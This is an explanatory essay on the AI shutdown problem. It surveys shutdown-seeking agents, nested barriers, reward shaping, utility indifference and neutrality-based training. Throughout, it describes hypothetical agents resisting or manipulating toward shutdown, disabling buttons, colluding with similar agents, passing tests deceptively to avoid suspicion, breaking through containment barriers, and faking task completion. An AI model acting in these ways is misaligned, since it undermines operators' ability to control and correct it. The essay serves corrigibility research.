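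In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the agent would only get itself switched off. This ignores any harm the agent might do while persuading people. In the published version, they take the problem more seriously and argue that the barriers should be designed so that the agent can get shut down more easily by doing its work than by causing trouble.

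An operator can discourage misbehavior by shutting down a misbehaving agent slowly. The operator first cuts the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, then switches it off completely later. Suppose the assigned work takes 50 steps and a slow shutdown takes 100. If immediate shutdown is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, working is worth about 0.61 and misbehaving about 0.37. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the values are 0.995 and 0.990, so the agent would misbehave if that were even 1% more likely to succeed. A slow shutdown also works only if the operator can still control the agent's computing power.

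The draft also suggests distinguishing a "happy" shutdown that the agent wants from a "sad" one that it wants to avoid. People could then threaten a misbehaving agent with the sad one. But this would give the agent a reason to resist one kind of shutdown, which brings back part of the original problem.

If people often have to switch agents off before the work is finished, companies may prefer less safe agents that get more done. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents while developing and testing a new training process, then releasing agents with ordinary goals. The released agents would have no reason to provoke their users into switching them off, but they would also lack the tripwire.

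### Why the sign of the reward matters

To train a shutdown-seeking agent, Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a shutdown button in its training environment and giving it a large reward whenever it presses the button. But the agent might learn the goal of pressing the button instead of the goal of being shut down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

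They point to an older idea that doesn't involve a button. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. At each step the model assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these can add up to less than 100%. If it gives the only two possible observations probabilities of 60% and 30%, then 10% is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning it will never observe or do anything again.

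The agent earns nothing after it dies, so it values death at exactly 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if every reward in life is at least 0, and the best if every reward is negative. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works will avoid any action certain to kill it immediately if rewards are nonnegative, and will take such an action whenever one is available if rewards are negative.

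This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 a step by working, 0.2 by idling, and 0 once it is dead. After the designer subtracts 1, working earns −0.3 and idling earns −0.8, so working is still better than idling. But death still earns 0, so it is now the best option instead of the worst.

An agent built this way would try to shut itself down as soon as it became capable enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. Its designers wouldn't have to specify in advance which abilities were too dangerous. Martin and colleagues propose this only tentatively, because such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to shut itself down. It would also try to act quickly, because every step would carry a penalty.

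They also found that when an agent has to learn about its environment, each risk it survives makes it more confident that it is safe, even if it has only been lucky. The agent can never observe its own death, which is the one event that would prove it wrong.

The same reasoning suggests that an unreliable shutdown button could be more dangerous than it seems. Suppose an agent that wants to shut down thinks there is an equal chance that its button works half the time or that it never works. After the button fails three times, the agent gives only an 11% chance that it ever works, and may start looking for another way to shut down.

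### Staying on to collect the reward

Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem concerned conflating means with ends, point out that rewarding an agent for progress toward shutdown, as well as for shutdown itself, could keep it running. Designers may want to add these rewards so that the agent learns faster, but an agent that earns a reward for each step toward shutdown may stay on to keep collecting them.

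A small reward is enough. Suppose shutdown is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent can earn a reward of *x* at every step in which it is nearly ready to shut down but doesn't. If it waits one step and then shuts down, it gets

*x + 0.99 × 1.*

This is more than 1 whenever *x* is above 0.01. The agent faces the same choice at every later step, so it never shuts down. If *x* is 0.02, staying on forever is worth 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as shutting down.

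For a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is only 0.001. An impatient agent would be less likely to linger but more reckless about the barriers. With a discount factor of 0.9, a shutdown it can earn in 50 steps is worth only about 0.005 to it now, so it would prefer a 1% chance of forcing its way to the button immediately, even if a failed attempt meant it could never shut down.

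The designer could make limited use of the negative rewards just described by penalizing the agent for every step it stays on. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the reward for lingering has to exceed 0.06 before the agent gains by lingering. Potential-based shaping would also remove the reason to linger, if the designer knows which rewards are for progress.

### A second goal and two barriers

Conitzer considers an agent whose primary goal is shutdown and whose secondary goal is some useful task. Two barriers surround the agent, one inside the other, with an off switch between them. The inner barrier should be just weak enough that any agent with a worrying ability can get through, and the outer one should be as strong as possible. The agent would do the task because it can't shut itself down, and nobody would have to promise to open the barriers afterward. It would also know that its designers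 want it to use the switch and not break through the outer barrier.

In this design, the shutdown goal is an extra safeguard, and designers can first use every other method they have to make the secondary goal safe. Conitzer allows that adding a shutdown goal could make things worse, since an AI system that escaped everyone's control might turn out to be good for people, but few designers would want to count on that luck.

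The agent should shut down "gracefully and quickly", in Conitzer's words, and these two requirements can conflict. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has started constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it has to take the building apart first, part of the agent will stay active for hours or days. Like an organization, the agent may need time to wind down, and during that time it can do things its designers didn't intend.

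Conitzer also describes when the design would guarantee safety. Conitzer represents an AI system's abilities as a list of levels, one for each ability. For every dangerous list, there must be a lower one that meets four conditions. If all four hold, people will never create an AI system with dangerous abilities.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The lower abilities are enough to get through the inner barrier | Designers overlook a dangerous ability that doesn't help with the barrier |
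| People test a system with abilities between the lower and the dangerous level before they try anything stronger | Abilities jump from safe to dangerous between one system and the next |
| That system gets out and presses the switch immediately | It has learned a different goal, or delays to do something else first |
| People then stop creating stronger systems | They strengthen the inner barrier and carry on |

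The third assumption could fail even if the agent takes its instructions seriously. If earlier training has taught it to complete every objective it receives, it may put off shutting down until it has finished the secondary task. An agent that knows of other agents in the same position might also delay its own shutdown to help them shut down. This can be rational under evidential decision theory, in which an action's value depends partly on what it indicates about the world. The agent's decision to help is evidence that similar agents will help it.

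The last assumption, that people will heed the warning when an agent shuts itself down, is probably the weakest. The owner loses a product and learns that a stronger barrier might make the next version more profitable. Conitzer worries about an arms race in which companies keep raising the barrier to get more work out of systems that are already uncomfortably capable. Studying each shutdown before restarting would help, but people could still explain away each warning.

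Repeated restarts would also favor agents that have lost their shutdown goal. Suppose a company strengthens the barrier and restarts its agent each time it shuts down, until one version keeps working. That version may be unable to get past the barrier, or it may no longer have the goal of shutting down. Both will look like a success to the company, although the second wouldn't shut down if it got past the barrier. To tell them apart, the company could occasionally open the barrier and check that the agent still shuts down, though an agent with another goal might shut down during the test to avoid suspicion.

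An agent could also suddenly succeed in shutting down after years of useful work, when people have come to depend on it. To make this less likely, Conitzer suggests designing the inner barrier so that an agent either finds a way through right away or never does. This should also keep the agent from spending too much time trying to escape, since it would soon do better to give up and do the assigned task.

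### Accepting shutdown without seeking it

Other researchers want an agent that accepts shutdown when people ask for it but doesn't try to bring it about. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

- it shuts down when someone presses the button;
- it doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button;
- it doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it;
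- any new agents that it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button, but the size of that reward is a problem. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 units to it and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of that value to lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

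| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent pressing | Provoke pressing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | prevent |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | leave it alone |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | provoke |

The agent leaves the button alone if the reward is close to the value of its normal work. But that value changes with the agent's prospects, so a fixed reward won't stay close to it. If the agent loses almost nothing by meddling with the button, the reward has to match the value almost exactly. Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will try to keep it that way, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it.

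One remedy is utility indifference, a method that adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown reward plus a correction,

*expected value of normal work if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody does.*

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of shutdown. Soares and colleagues show that it still fails three of their requirements in important cases. It won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure the machines it builds shut down when someone presses the button, because the correction makes up for any loss. Before anyone presses the button, it acts as if nobody ever will.

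The agent may also try to avoid bad news. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when normal work is worth 10, so the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent would therefore build the arm, which would shut it down whenever the coin landed tails. If there were already an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it, preventing its own shutdown.

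Requiring the agent to protect its off switch above all else doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues note that it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down if asked. This would be the same kind of entrenchment as in the paperclip example, except that the agent's goal would be to protect its off switch rather than to make paperclips.

Thornley's own proposal is for agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, though they may have strong preferences between runs of the same length. The intended result is neutrality, meaning that the agent won't give up anything it values just to make a longer or shorter run more likely. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

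| Choice | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 5 paperclips | 10% chance, 50 paperclips | 9.5 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 4 paperclips | 90% chance, 49 paperclips | 44.5 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. Allowing shutdown gets it one more paperclip in each case, so it allows shutdown. Unlike utility indifference, this approach doesn't depend on setting two values exactly equal.

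Researchers train such agents by giving them less reward when they keep choosing runs of the same length. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents in grid-shaped worlds learned to pursue their goals well within each run length and to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to language models, giving four models choices in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The rate at which they paid was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for conventionally trained models, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where the models had little to gain. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the models were choosing answers to questions rather than carrying out long tasks.

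Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. In one of the grid worlds, an agent can press a button that makes the run longer and gives it time to collect more coins. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* observes that a neutral agent will press it only some of the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. People often want an agent to keep working when there is more good to do, and a neutral agent would leave some of that work undone. The same paper suggests that an agent that cares about people might accept shutdown for a simpler reason, because an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. But this relies on the agent caring about people, and a separate safeguard is supposed to reduce that reliance.

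Neither utility indifference nor neutrality gives an agent a reason to stop when its work is over. A neutral agent that has made its thousand paperclips may go on counting them, because for a run of any given length, checking gives it a slightly better result. It should let people switch it off, but somebody has to remember to do so. A shutdown-seeking agent would want to stop as soon as it had finished its task, but if its operator forgot to remove the barrier to shutdown, it would be stuck and might cause trouble to get attention. Barriers that open automatically when the task is done would avoid this, provided that the agent can't fake finishing the task.
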